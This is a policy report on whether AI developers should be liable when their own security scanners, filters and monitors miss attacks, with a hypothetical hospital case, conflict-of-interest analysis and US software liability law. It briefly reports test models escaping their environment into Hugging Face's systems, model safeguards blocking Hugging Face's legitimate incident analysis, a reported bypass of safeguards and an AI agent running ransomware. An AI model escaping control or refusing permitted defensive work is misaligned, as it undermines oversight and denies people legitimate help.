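# Should AI developers be liable for harms their own safety products fail to stop?

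## What AI developers sell and what liability means

Several companies that train AI models also supply tools meant to protect people from what such models can do. A hospital can rent a model from Anthropic or OpenAI and have the same company search the hospital's software for security holes. If a protective tool misses an attack, liability law decides whether the injured party can recover some or all of its losses from the company that supplied the tool. Because AI legislation is moving slowly in the US Congress, lawsuits under existing laws are one of the main routes to redress for now, as Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* notes.

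In this report, a developer is a company that trains an AI model and offers it to others. A safety product is a tool the developer sells or supplies to detect, block or repair harm. A customer is a person or organisation that buys or uses the model or the safety product.

### Models, safeguards and safety products

The basic product is access to a model. Customers send it text or code over the internet and pay by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of the strongest models on general sale, lists prices of $8 per million tokens sent in and $40 per million returned. That price includes built-in safeguards, which are part of the service and not sold separately. Fable's safeguards flag many questions about cybersecurity and biology and pass them to less capable models. Security teams and life scientists that Anthropic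 has vetted can get the same underlying model with fewer restrictions at the same starting price, according to a companion page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Security scanners come closer to being separate products. A scanner reads the customer's code and looks for vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use to break in. Anthropic opened its scanner, Claude Security, to all its Enterprise customers in April 2026. Each finding comes with a confidence rating, a severity estimate and repair instructions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026). OpenAI's *Codex Security* describes a similar scanner that first maps where an attacker could get in, then tries to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated environment before reporting it. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that the scanner covered more than 30 million commits (saved changes to code) across more than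 30,000 codebases between March and June 2026.

Neither scanner repairs the customer's code until a person approves the change, so a flaw can stay open long after the scanner has found it. Anthropic's scan of over 1,000 open-source projects turned up 1,587 confirmed vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 of them to the volunteers and foundations that maintain the software, and by May 22, 2026 the maintainers had patched 75.

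Anthropic and OpenAI brand their safety products separately, but the billing is less separate. Anthropic charges for scans as ordinary token use with "no separate add-on", according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). OpenAI also bills by the token once a customer has opted in.

Content filters check what goes into a model and what comes out. Google Cloud's *Model Armor* works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others as well as Google's own Gemini, so a developer's filter may well be guarding a competitor's model. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announces a free OpenAI classifier that anyone can download, run and modify. The customer writes the policy, the classifier checks whether a message breaks it, and the customer decides "how, if at all" to use the verdict. This is very different from a service that OpenAI runs and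 monitors itself, and a court would probably take that difference into account.

A monitor tracks what a model or a network does and raises an alarm or blocks an action. Anthropic announced one alongside a new model at the start of September 2026, and Axios suggested in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that future releases could follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that serious misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange separately and then discarding it is not enough. The customer therefore stores a rolling window of its traffic with the model, and Anthropic's automated systems search that traffic for signs such as stolen passwords or attempts to build cyberweapons. Any alarm goes straight to the customer's staff, without an Anthropic employee having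 to look at it. Anthropic does not charge for the service and is introducing it in phases. Its page for Mythos 5.2 still describes the monitor as forthcoming.

AI developers also run programmes that reserve the most dangerous capabilities for defenders. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing around Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release generally because it judged that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple, JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. About 150 more organisations joined in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

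Since October 6 the members have been moving into a wider scheme with three levels of access, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The lowest level covers defensive work such as incident response and is open to individuals. The middle level adds authorised break-in testing. The highest covers tests on systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews every applicant for it together with the US government. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies.

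OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. In August it offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses fewer security requests, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI is offering $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to local governments, community banks, operators of critical infrastructure and others, according to the programme's current page, *Daybreak*.

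Many customers will get these capabilities indirectly. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and other security companies build Claude into their own platforms, and OpenAI has a partner programme that works the same way. A hospital that buys protection from such a company may have no contract with the AI developer.

### A hospital, a model and a monitor

A hypothetical case helps separate the legal questions. A hospital group pays a developer $2 million a year for a model and another $500,000 a year for a monitor that scans the group's computer network for intruders. Criminals break in, the monitor fails to detect the attack, and the group loses $40 million.

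The case has two versions. In the own-model version, the criminals carry out the attack with the developer's model, through an account they have opened with the developer. In the outside-attack version, they use nothing from the developer and work with a model that another company has put online for anyone to download. The monitor and the loss are the same in both versions. The case does not specify whether the monitor was badly designed or whether the hospital had neglected its own defences.

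The example simplifies the market. Anthropic's monitor covers traffic to and from Anthropic's models, not a customer's whole network, and it is free. A flat yearly fee for network-wide protection is closer to what a security company charges. Combining the two businesses in one developer makes the liability question clearest, because the same firm is then paid for both the capability and the defence.

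### Three situations that the question runs together

Own-model harm is harm done by or with a developer's own model that the developer's safety product did not stop. In the nearest real case, in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, reached the internet and spent about two and a half days inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident matches only part of the definition, because the intruders were a developer's own models but Aspen Digital's account mentions no OpenAI safety product protecting Hugging Face. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident.

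The argument for making the developer pay looks strong here. The developer built the capability that did the damage and chose who could use it. In the hospital case it also had two chances to stop the attack, once when the criminals used the model and again when the monitor should have noticed the intrusion. Even a hospital that had never bought the monitor could complain that the developer missed the first chance. The argument against liability is that the criminals misused a general-purpose tool that many other customers use lawfully.

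An outside attack is harm that a developer's safety product failed to stop and that was done without the developer's own model. Such attacks no longer need a leading American developer's model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model free to download, trailed the leading models by only four to seven months. In the summer of 2026 the security firm Sysdig reported what it believed was the first ransomware attack run from end to end by an AI agent, which rewrote its own attack code in 31 seconds when it had to. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) Aspen Digital, which recounts both findings, does not name the model used in the attack Sysdig reported. A victim may not learn for months, or ever, which model was used, and so whether it suffered own-model harm or an outside attack.

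If the attack did come from outside, the developer is much like a burglar-alarm company, because it didn't cause the attack. The hospital can fault it only for failing to provide the protection it promised, and perhaps for leading the hospital to pass up another monitor it would have bought instead. If the developer had to pay for every attack that got through, it would in effect be insuring the hospital for the price of a monitor.

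Product-caused harm needs no attacker. A monitor can crash the systems it runs on, or lock a doctor out of a patient's record because the request looked suspicious. Hugging Face had a mild version of this problem during the July incident. When its staff tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, and the company had to use GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. Those safeguards were built into the models and had not been sold to Hugging Face as a security tool, but a monitor that blocks legitimate work does the same kind of damage.

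This is legally the most familiar of the three situations because the product itself did the harm, so nobody has to ask whether its maker should have stopped someone else. Avoiding it also conflicts with avoiding the other two, because a developer can usually make a monitor miss fewer attacks by making it more sensitive, which also makes it interrupt more honest work. Anthropic already warns vetted security teams to expect some blocks on work that their access permits. A rule that punished only missed attacks would push developers towards monitors that hospitals could hardly tolerate.

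### The legal notions

A party that breaks a contract owes the other party compensation. A warranty is a promise, usually part of the contract, about what a product is or will do. If the developer had promised that the monitor would detect a named type of attack, and the criminals used that type, the hospital could claim for breach of warranty without showing that anyone had been careless. If the developer had promised only reasonable efforts, the hospital would have a much harder case.

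Contracts mostly protect the people who sign them. The hospital's patients have no contract with the developer, though an attack that shuts down an emergency department may hurt them most. Bruce Schneier and David Lie made this point about Project Glasswing in their April 2026 essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. They wrote that Anthropic will miss things, and that when the flaw is in a hospital's software, "the cost will be borne by people who never had a say."

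People without a contract usually turn to negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. A claimant has to prove four elements:

- **Duty.** The developer owed this claimant reasonable care. US law imposes no general duty to rescue strangers from criminals, so this element can decide the outside-attack version by itself.
- **Breach.** The developer did less than a reasonable company would have done, for instance by ignoring test results that showed the monitor was blind to a common type of intrusion.
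- **Causation.** The lapse led to the loss. If a careful developer's monitor would have missed the attack too, the claim fails here.
- **Damage.** The claimant suffered a loss that the law compensates. Bodily injury qualifies. Purely financial loss often does not, because of what lawyers call the economic loss rule.

Breach is hard to show when nobody can tell why a model did what it did. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts can often decide such cases without examining the model's inner workings. If a driverless car runs a red light, a judge may infer fault from that alone. The inference is weaker when a monitor misses an attack, because even a good monitor misses some.

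Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must pay for injury caused by a defective product however careful the manufacturer was, so the dispute is over what counts as a defect. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expects US courts to refuse strict liability for AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. By contrast, an EU directive that applies from December 2026 makes it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software. The directive protects individuals, so it could help an injured patient but not the hospital as a company.

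A claimant who wins gets damages, a sum of money meant to put the claimant back where it would have been without the wrong. US courts can add punitive damages for outrageous conduct. Several defendants may share the damages, and Axios lists the model maker, the cloud provider, the company that adapted the model and the user who gave the instructions as possibilities. In the hospital case, a court could also reduce the award to account for the hospital's own mistakes.

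Liability applies after someone has suffered a loss and sued, though the threat of a lawsuit is supposed to make companies careful beforehand. Regulation sets requirements in advance and can be enforced even when nobody has been harmed. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators can fine a company for failing to label AI-generated content, whether or not the content misled anyone. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models for about two and a half weeks over a reported way around their safeguards, without waiting for an injured party to come forward. Fines go to the state, so a developer could pay one for a bad monitor without the hospital recovering any of its $40 million loss.

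## The conflict of interest in selling both the model and the protection

The developer in the hospital case sells a monitor that guards against attacks, including those made with its own model. Critics call this kind of arrangement a conflict of interest. If they are right, a court or legislature has a reason to treat the developer more strictly than a security company that sells only monitors.

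### What counts as a conflict

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for medicine, defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk that professional judgment or actions" concerning a primary interest will be unduly influenced by a secondary one. For a doctor, the patient's welfare is primary and a drug company's consulting fee is secondary. The conflict exists whether or not the fee changes a prescription. It comes from the doctor's situation and implies nothing about her character, so she can't remove it by insisting that money would never sway her. This definition is practical because outsiders can rarely establish anyone's motives, and by the time someone competent has judged the decision itself, the patient may already have suffered.

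Marc Rodwin, a law professor at Suffolk University, thinks this definition strays from legal usage. In *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, he traces the concept to the law of fiduciaries, people such as trustees whom others entrust with their property or affairs. On his account, someone has a conflict if they have an obligation to serve a party or perform a role, and incentives or rival loyalties that encourage them to breach it. The obligation separates a conflict from ordinary profit-seeking. A shop that charges as much as it can for a lock has no conflict, because nobody expects it to act for the buyer, but a consultant who advises the buyer on locks while taking a commission from one manufacturer does. If he knowingly recommends a bad lock for the commission, he also acts in bad faith.

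Selling access to a model looks more like running the shop, but supplying a monitor is closer to the consultant's job because the hospital relies on the developer to decide what counts as suspicious and what to report. Rodwin notes that courts and legislatures have extended conflict-of-interest rules beyond fiduciaries to others with a legal duty to serve a particular party. But a court could well decide that the hospital, which has its own lawyers and security staff, simply bought a product.

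Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, would impose stricter duties on developers of AI assistants. He argues that a developer takes on a fiduciary's duties when it designs an assistant that invites people to rely on it over weeks or months, and that a conflict of interest then breaches the duty of loyalty even if nobody is harmed. His example is an assistant tuned to keep users engaged. A hospital group buying a monitor is much better able to protect itself than someone confiding in a chatbot. The business-ethics entry *Conflict of Interest* takes a milder view. It holds that being in a conflict is not unethical in itself, but that a party should avoid conflicts where possible, and otherwise disclose them and, if possible, let someone else decide. This view is also closer to how damages work outside fiduciary law, where the hospital could not claim damages for a conflict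 that caused it no loss.

### Testing the premises

The argument against selling both the model and the protection has three premises. The developer influences how much danger its customers face, it earns money from protecting them, and it knows more than they do about both products. A company in that position may leave the model less safe than it could be, overstate what the monitor can do, or keep quiet about the monitor's failures. None of this has to be planned, since managers could simply keep postponing safety work that would reduce demand for the monitor.

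How much the developer influences the danger depends on how many attacks involve its own model, because controlling that model does nothing to prevent the others. Suppose that only a tenth of the attacks hospitals worry about involve it. Making the model perfectly safe would then remove only about a tenth of the reason to buy a monitor, so the developer would have little revenue to protect by leaving it unsafe. A developer has the most influence when its model is far ahead of anything attackers can get elsewhere. Surnow, in *Who Pays?*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes Anthropic after the Mythos announcement as both the largest threat to cybersecurity and the primary solution. But she also counts OpenAI's models and freely available Chinese ones among the threats. The best downloadable models are only months behind, so no developer is likely to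 hold such a position for long.

It is less clear than it seems whether the developer earns money from the remedy. Surnow reports that Anthropic's valuation and the demand for Claude boomed after Mythos. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared Anthropic's approach to building a bomb and then announcing, "We will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. But Altman runs a competitor with a similar programme, and the $100 million Anthropic had announced was in usage credits, not a price.

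Anthropic's monitor is free too, which changes the incentive. A developer that gives a monitor away gains nothing directly when customers feel less safe, but because it pays for the computing, it has a reason to run the monitor as cheaply as possible. It may also recover the cost indirectly, if hesitant hospitals decide to rent the model because the monitor comes with it.

The premise about knowledge is the strongest. In their essay on Mythos, Schneier and Lie complained that Anthropic had not disclosed how often the model flagged sound code as vulnerable. Anthropic had reported that security contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of the cases they reviewed, but that figure doesn't cover the model's unfiltered output. Researchers found that similar models that caught nearly every real bug also reported plausible flaws in code that was already correct. A hospital choosing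 a monitor has the same difficulty because it needs to know the catch rate and the false alarm rate. Usually only the developer has enough data to estimate them, and even the developer cannot count intrusions that nobody noticed.

The hospital does know some things better than the developer, such as which of its machines are old and who has access to them. Outsiders can also check some of a developer's claims. The security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published Mythos findings with smaller, public models.

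Only one of the three suspected kinds of misconduct, leaving the model less safe in order to sell monitors, requires a company to sell both. Every security vendor is tempted to overstate its product. Any monitor company would also rather not publicise an attack it missed, but a developer whose own model carried out the attack has a second failure to hide.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer could spend $1 million a year to make its model harder to misuse. This would cut customers' expected losses (the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability) by $10 million a year. It would also cut the developer's monitor sales by $3 million, because customers would feel less need for a monitor. The change is worth making for the developer and its customers taken together, because it prevents $10 million of losses for $1 million, and the $3 million the developer loses in sales is money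 its customers save.

If the developer bears none of the losses and buyers pay nothing extra for a safer model, the developer ends up $4 million worse off, because it spends $1 million and loses $3 million in sales. If it has to bear the losses, it also saves $10 million and ends up $6 million better off.

A developer with no monitor business would not make the change voluntarily either, because it would lose $1 million, so this example does not show that the conflict is to blame. The table compares the two companies and adds cases in which buyers would pay more for a safer model.

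| Situation | Developer sells model and monitor | Developer sells only the model |
|---|---|---|
| No liability, buyers pay nothing extra | −$4 million | −$1 million |
| No liability, buyers pay $2 million more | −$2 million | +$1 million |
| No liability, buyers pay $5 million more | +$1 million | +$4 million |
| Developer bears the losses | +$6 million | +$9 million |

If buyers would pay $5 million more for a safer model, both companies make the improvement and the conflict of interest has no practical effect. The conflict changes the outcome only when buyers would pay between $1 million and $4 million more, because a model-only company then makes the improvement and the combined company does not. Below $1 million, buyers do not pay enough for safety, perhaps because they cannot see it, and splitting the combined company in two would not help.

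The conflict also raises the amount of liability needed to get the developer to make the change. A company that sold only the model would make it if it expected to bear just over 10% of the losses the change would prevent, while a company that also sold the protection would need to expect to bear more than 40%. This difference could matter a good deal, because many victims never sue and many claims settle cheaply.

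The example counts all revenue from the monitor as profit. If a monitoring service that brings in $3 million costs $2 million to run, the developer loses only $1 million when sales fall, and its total loss without liability shrinks from $4 million to $2 million. The example also ignores other ways a safer model could affect sales. It may lose customers by refusing more honest requests, or attract cautious customers who also buy the monitor. The $10 million covers only customers' losses, but patients may be hurt as well, and the hospital may not be willing to pay extra to protect them. Finally, the example assumes that the developer can predict the losses, that courts would make it pay for exactly those losses, and that customers would be as careful as before.

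### Microsoft and the Ascension breach

The closest precedent concerns Microsoft, which sells both the Windows operating system and security services for it. On September 10, Senator Ron Wyden (2025) wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, asking it to hold Microsoft responsible for "gross cybersecurity negligence". His main example was Ascension, one of the largest non-profit hospital systems in the United States.

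Ascension told Wyden's staff that in February 2024 a contractor using one of its laptops clicked on a malicious link in a Bing search result. From that laptop the intruders reached the server that managed Ascension's user accounts, then sent ransomware to thousands of other computers and stole data on 5.6 million patients. The ransomware attack came in May, according to Reuters' *US Senator Wyden pushes FTC to investigate Microsoft for 'gross cybersecurity negligence'* (2025). The breach caused life-threatening disruption at 140 hospitals, according to Schneier's *Microsoft Is Finally Killing RC4*.

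Wyden put much of the blame on a default setting. Windows still accepted RC4, an encryption method from the 1980s that experts had warned against for more than a decade, although it also supported a far stronger one. His staff urged Microsoft to warn its customers in July 2024. That October the company published technical guidance and said it was working on an update to disable RC4, but eleven months later it had not released the update. Wyden likened Microsoft to "an arsonist selling firefighting services to their victims", writing that it had meanwhile built a "multibillion dollar secondary business" selling security add-ons to organisations that could afford them.

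Microsoft replied that RC4 made up less than 0.1% of its traffic and that it discouraged customers from using it, but said that switching it off completely "would break many customer systems." In a longer version of the statement, published in SecurityWeek, Microsoft added that it planned to disable RC4 eventually and had been in touch with Wyden's office, but did not address the charge about the security business. The company told CyberScoop that new defaults would begin in early 2026 but gave no timetable for removing RC4 more widely.

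Later events supported both sides. In December 2025, Microsoft's *Beyond RC4 for Windows authentication* (2025) called it "crucial" to stop using RC4. According to Microsoft's *How to manage Kerberos KDC usage of RC4* (2026), an update in January 2026 began warning administrators, another in April changed the default, and a third in July removed the option of postponing the change. So Microsoft was able to make a change within a year of the letter that it had not made in the years before. But the same guidance warned that some devices that don't run Windows might no longer be able to log in, which is a serious concern for a hospital with a lot of old equipment.

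The letter is weaker evidence of a harmful conflict than the arsonist line suggests. Wyden established that Microsoft had both an unsafe default and a profitable security business, but not that it kept the default to sell more security. Plain neglect or worry about breaking old systems could also explain the delay. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that examined a 2023 Chinese intrusion through Microsoft's systems, judged the company's security culture "inadequate", but a company can have an inadequate security culture without profiting from it. Wyden's complaint also rests on what he calls Microsoft's near-monopoly over business computing, whereas a hospital that distrusts Anthropic can rent a model from OpenAI or Google.

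An FTC spokesperson acknowledged the letter and declined to comment further. Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reports that the agency has been asking Microsoft's competitors about its bundling of security software into Windows and Office, as part of a separate antitrust investigation that began before the letter. If Microsoft charges separately for security, it faces Wyden's complaint, but if it includes security in the base product, independent security companies can complain that they can't compete. An AI developer that gives its monitor away could face the same complaint from its competitors. In September 2026 the FTC also confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers but gave no details, according to Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks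 to Consumers* (2026).

### Auditors and credit rating agencies

Accountants have argued about a similar conflict for decades. *Who Owns the Trust Layer*, from the newsletter TinyFish, compares AI testing with financial auditing and notes that Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron but earned more than half of its Enron fees from other services. An auditor who challenged Enron's managers put both the audit fees and the other fees at risk.

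After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act bars an accounting firm that audits a public company from also selling it certain services, including bookkeeping, financial information system design and internal auditing. The firm may still give that client tax advice if the client's audit committee approves beforehand. The Act did not require firms to split up, and they may sell the banned services to companies they do not audit.

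Studies disagree about whether selling other services to audit clients made audits worse. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson, in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (2002), found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that bought relatively more of these services from their auditors. Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew challenged this result in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (2003). They adjusted their measure of manipulation for each company's performance and found no systematic evidence that the fees had compromised auditors.

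In *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (2004), William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz looked instead at companies that later had to correct their published accounts. They found no significant link between corrections and fees for systems design or internal auditing, two services Congress had banned auditors from selling to companies they audit. Companies that bought tax advice from their auditors corrected their accounts less often, perhaps because the tax work taught the auditors something useful. This modestly supports the idea that a supplier may do one job better by also doing another for the same customer.

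The evidence on credit rating agencies is less favorable to companies that sell both the model and the protection. A company that issues a bond usually pays the agency that rates it. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie studied a period in the 1970s when Moody's already charged issuers but Standard & Poor's still charged investors. On average, Moody's rated the same bonds higher. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

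Neither comparison fits the hospital case exactly. The rating agencies are more like a testing firm that a developer pays to approve its model, whereas the hospital pays for its own monitor. The auditors are closer, since they had a second source of income that candour could endanger. But honest accounts did not reduce demand for Andersen's consulting the way a safer model might reduce demand for monitors. Both histories help show whether a developer would report failures candidly, but they offer little evidence about whether it would leave its model unsafe.

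### The case for a single supplier

The developer knows its model better than anyone else. It has seen the test results and the attempts at misuse, and it can adjust the monitor when the model changes. An outside company has to learn much of this from the developer or do without. Safety tools that come with the model may also get more use. TinyFish criticises the combination but says that many teams never get around to setting up separate tests, so running tests by default on a platform leads to more testing.

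Reputation also gives the developer a reason to protect the hospital well. If the monitor fails and the hospital leaves, a company that sells only monitors loses $500,000 a year. The developer may also lose the model contract, for a total of $2.5 million a year, so it has five times as much revenue at stake. For example, Bloomberg notes that a series of damaging hacks put increasing pressure on Microsoft to offer stronger security in its core products.

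It works less well when customers cannot tell whose product failed or have nowhere else to go. Senator Ron Wyden's office argued in *Wyden Calls for FTC Investigation of Microsoft* (2025) that Microsoft's dominant position had kept its security record from affecting its federal contracts. Even $2.5 million a year is small compared with a $40 million loss.

Buying from one company also gives the hospital one party to call during an attack and one to sue afterwards. Two suppliers can each blame the other, and a warning that one sees may never reach the other. But two suppliers are less likely to share a weakness. If the developer built its monitor on the same model, training data and assumptions about how attackers behave, the monitor may miss the same attacks that the model's own safeguards miss. Which effect is larger will vary by product, and a hospital could get some evidence by running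 two monitors on the same recorded traffic.

### Whether to separate the businesses

A Sarbanes-Oxley rule for AI would let developers sell monitors, but not to customers who rent their models. The hospital would have to rent the model from one company and buy the monitor from another. This would remove the developer's temptation to keep its own customers anxious. It would also remove the advantages of a single supplier, even in cases of outside attack, where the conflict of interest is weakest.

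Built-in safeguards have to stay with whoever runs the model. Anthropic's monitor is easier to separate, because the customer already stores the traffic it searches and could let another company search it. But that company might well run its search on a leading developer's model, as several security firms already do, and then part of the hospital's fee would still go to a developer. Surnow suggests that AI companies or a trusted third party could scan the networks of small and foreign firms that cannot get the strongest models, but only the third party would reduce the conflict of interest.

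Lawmakers and courts have often allowed conflicts of interest instead of requiring separation. Rodwin explains that they tolerate a conflict when a ban would end a valuable activity and the dependent party can protect itself, usually only if that party is told of the conflict and consents. American financial regulation lets some firms act as both brokers and dealers on this basis. But telling the hospital that one company sells both products would give it no new information, since both appear on its bill. It would learn far more from a record of the attacks that the monitor missed.

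Lange says a fiduciary should eliminate a conflict of interest if possible, otherwise neutralise it so that it cannot shape decisions, and stop the activity if neither works. To neutralise a conflict, he proposes measures such as separate teams and independent reviewers. At an AI developer, the people who decide how safe the model must be would not be responsible for monitor sales, and reviewers with no commercial tie to the developer would check its figures. Schneier and Lie similarly ask for independent audits and compulsory publication of overall performance figures. These measures would preserve most of the advantages of a single supplier while directly addressing the gap in knowledge, which is the best-supported part of the case against having one.

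They do require an independent tester, and developers have been buying companies that could fill that role. In March 2026 OpenAI agreed to acquire Promptfoo, whose tools automatically attack a customer's AI application to find weaknesses. In *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo* (2026), OpenAI promised to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents in businesses, and to keep developing the open-source version. The announcement contains no commitment to independent governance.

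Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the tool would remain open source and keep supporting many companies' models. They argued that working inside OpenAI, with access to research on the models, would help customers catch vulnerabilities earlier. They reported that 350,000 developers had used the tool, as had teams at more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, Promptfoo's website also listed teams at Anthropic and Google as users. Some of OpenAI's main competitors had therefore been testing their work with a tool that OpenAI was about to own.

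By June the promise about open source appeared to be holding. OpenAI's *Moving from OpenAI Evals to Promptfoo* (2026) announced that the company was winding down its own testing product and recommended Promptfoo, described as an open-source tool that lets users choose the model provider. By contrast, when OpenAI earlier took on the team behind Context.ai, another maker of testing tools, that company's products were to be phased out, according to AIChief's *OpenAI Acquires Context.ai Team to Advance AI Model Testing* (2025).

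Promptfoo's open code gives users some protection, because they can inspect the tests and continue with their own copy if OpenAI neglects the project. But TinyFish's *OpenAI Buys Promptfoo* points out that a copy would not so easily gain the project's 248 contributors or its adoption by large companies. The newsletter also reports that the tool's attack tests used an OpenAI model as the default grader. A hospital that wanted an independent check on an OpenAI model would at least have to change that setting, and might prefer a tester that OpenAI does not own.

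## Software vendor liability before and after the 2023 US cyber strategy

Even if the developer kept its two businesses apart, the hospital would still need a legal basis for recovering its $40 million. A US court would start from the rules that apply to ordinary software, and those rules have let sellers off lightly. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, concludes that software developers face essentially no liability in tort for purely financial harm, such as the cost of a ransomware attack. (Tort law covers negligence, product liability and other civil wrongs that do not depend on a contract.)

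### The economic loss rule

The main reason is the economic loss rule, under which people have a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure others, but no general duty to avoid accidentally costing them money. If a ship's captain carelessly hits a bridge, its owner can claim the cost of repairs, but a shop that loses business because nobody can cross usually gets nothing.

A court therefore looks first at the kind of loss. The rule does not apply if a product's failure physically injures someone or damages other property. But cancelled operations, overtime and the cost of rebuilding computer systems are financial losses, and they probably make up most of the hospital's $40 million. The law's reason for refusing such claims depends on whether the two sides had a contract.

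When a plaintiff has never dealt with the defendant, judges worry about unlimited liability. One mistake can cost a company's customers money, then those customers' own customers and suppliers, until the total would bankrupt even a large firm. The attack on the hospital might also hurt others who have never dealt with the developer, including a laboratory that relies on the hospital's referrals and thousands of patients who pay for credit monitoring after their records are stolen.

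Judges want the parties to a contract to decide in advance who bears which risk. The Supreme Court gave this reason in *East River*, a 1986 case about ship turbines that had damaged only themselves. The hospital could have asked the developer to guarantee that the monitor would catch certain attacks, or it could have accepted a cheaper service and bought insurance. If the hospital could sue for negligence anyway, it might get a guarantee it had not paid for.

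The rule has an exception for deliberate wrongs such as fraud, so a developer that knowingly lied about its monitor's catch rate could not rely on it. Clients can also sue lawyers and other professionals for financial losses caused by careless work. The rule also varies by state. In 2014, a federal court hearing claims over the theft of customer data from the retailer Target examined the rule in eleven states and found that in six it did not, on its face, bar the claims. A hospital group's prospects may therefore depend partly on which state's law applies.

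The rule especially protects software companies because most programs can cause only financial harm. They can shut down computers, expose records or delete files, but they rarely control anything that could physically injure someone.

### Licences and cases of physical injury

The economic loss rule leaves customers to rely on their contracts, which makes sense if they can bargain over the terms, but software buyers rarely can. Sellers use standard licences that disclaim implied warranties (promises the law would otherwise read into a sale), exclude tort claims or limit damages. Courts routinely enforce these terms, even against customers who had no chance to negotiate, so customers are left with almost no remedy.

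A software vendor that expressly promised security would be liable for breaking that promise, but few vendors make one. Musser quotes the legal scholar Michael Scott, who wrote in 2008 that no reported decision had "unequivocally held" a software vendor in breach of an express warranty. The FTC has penalised companies for poor security, but these penalties do not compensate victims.

Suits over physical injury have gone further. Courts have let claims proceed over a heart monitor whose software fault burned a patient's heart and over a computer chip that made a truck stall in an intersection. A South Carolina case about a baby monitor is closer to the hospital's situation because the product was meant to give a warning. The monitor's alarm allegedly failed before a child died. The claimants lost because their expert evidence about the software was inadequate, but the court accepted that a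 design claim with better evidence could go forward.

In all three cases the code was part of a physical device, which makes product liability easier to apply, whereas a network monitor is usually just software. The economic loss rule would not bar a claim by a patient who was harmed because the attack closed the emergency department, but she would still have to prove that the developer owed her a duty and that its carelessness caused her injury.

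### From Nycum to the Solarium Commission

Lawyers have written about software liability since at least 1979, when Susan Nycum published an article on liability for malfunctioning computer programs. Security specialists later argued for vendor liability because they were frustrated that vendors spent so little on security. Schneier (2023), in *New National Cybersecurity Strategy*, says he has advocated it since at least 2003, and Dan Geer argued for it in 2014. According to Dempsey (2023), in *Cybersecurity's Third Rail*, reform stalled because manufacturers objected, policymakers feared it would hurt innovation, and the conceptual problems were hard.

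Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in 2019 to work out a national response to cyber threats. In March 2020, its *CSC Final Report* recommended making companies liable for damage from flaws they knew about and had not fixed. The commission reasoned that a customer who learns of a flaw can usually only wait for the maker's patch or take the system offline, which a hospital can hardly do. It cited research in which half of all vulnerabilities still had no patch more than 438 days after disclosure, and a quarter had none after three years. Severe flaws did not get patches any sooner than minor ones.

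The draft bill in the commission's *CSC Legislative Proposals* would let users of a product sue the company that made it over a flaw that was in a public database, that someone had reported to the company, or that the company had found itself. The company would meet its standard of care by releasing a patch within 90 days. Otherwise it would be liable if the flaw was a substantial factor in an attack that caused physical harm or more than $75,000 in financial loss. Damages could not exceed 15% of the company's revenue for the previous year.

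For these claims, the bill would have set aside the economic loss rule. The hospital could have recovered its full $40 million from any company with annual revenue of about $267 million or more, which a leading AI developer easily exceeds. A specialist security firm with revenue of $20 million would have owed at most $3 million for the same loss. A large developer would therefore have faced far higher damages than a small competitor, whether or not the developer had a conflict of interest.

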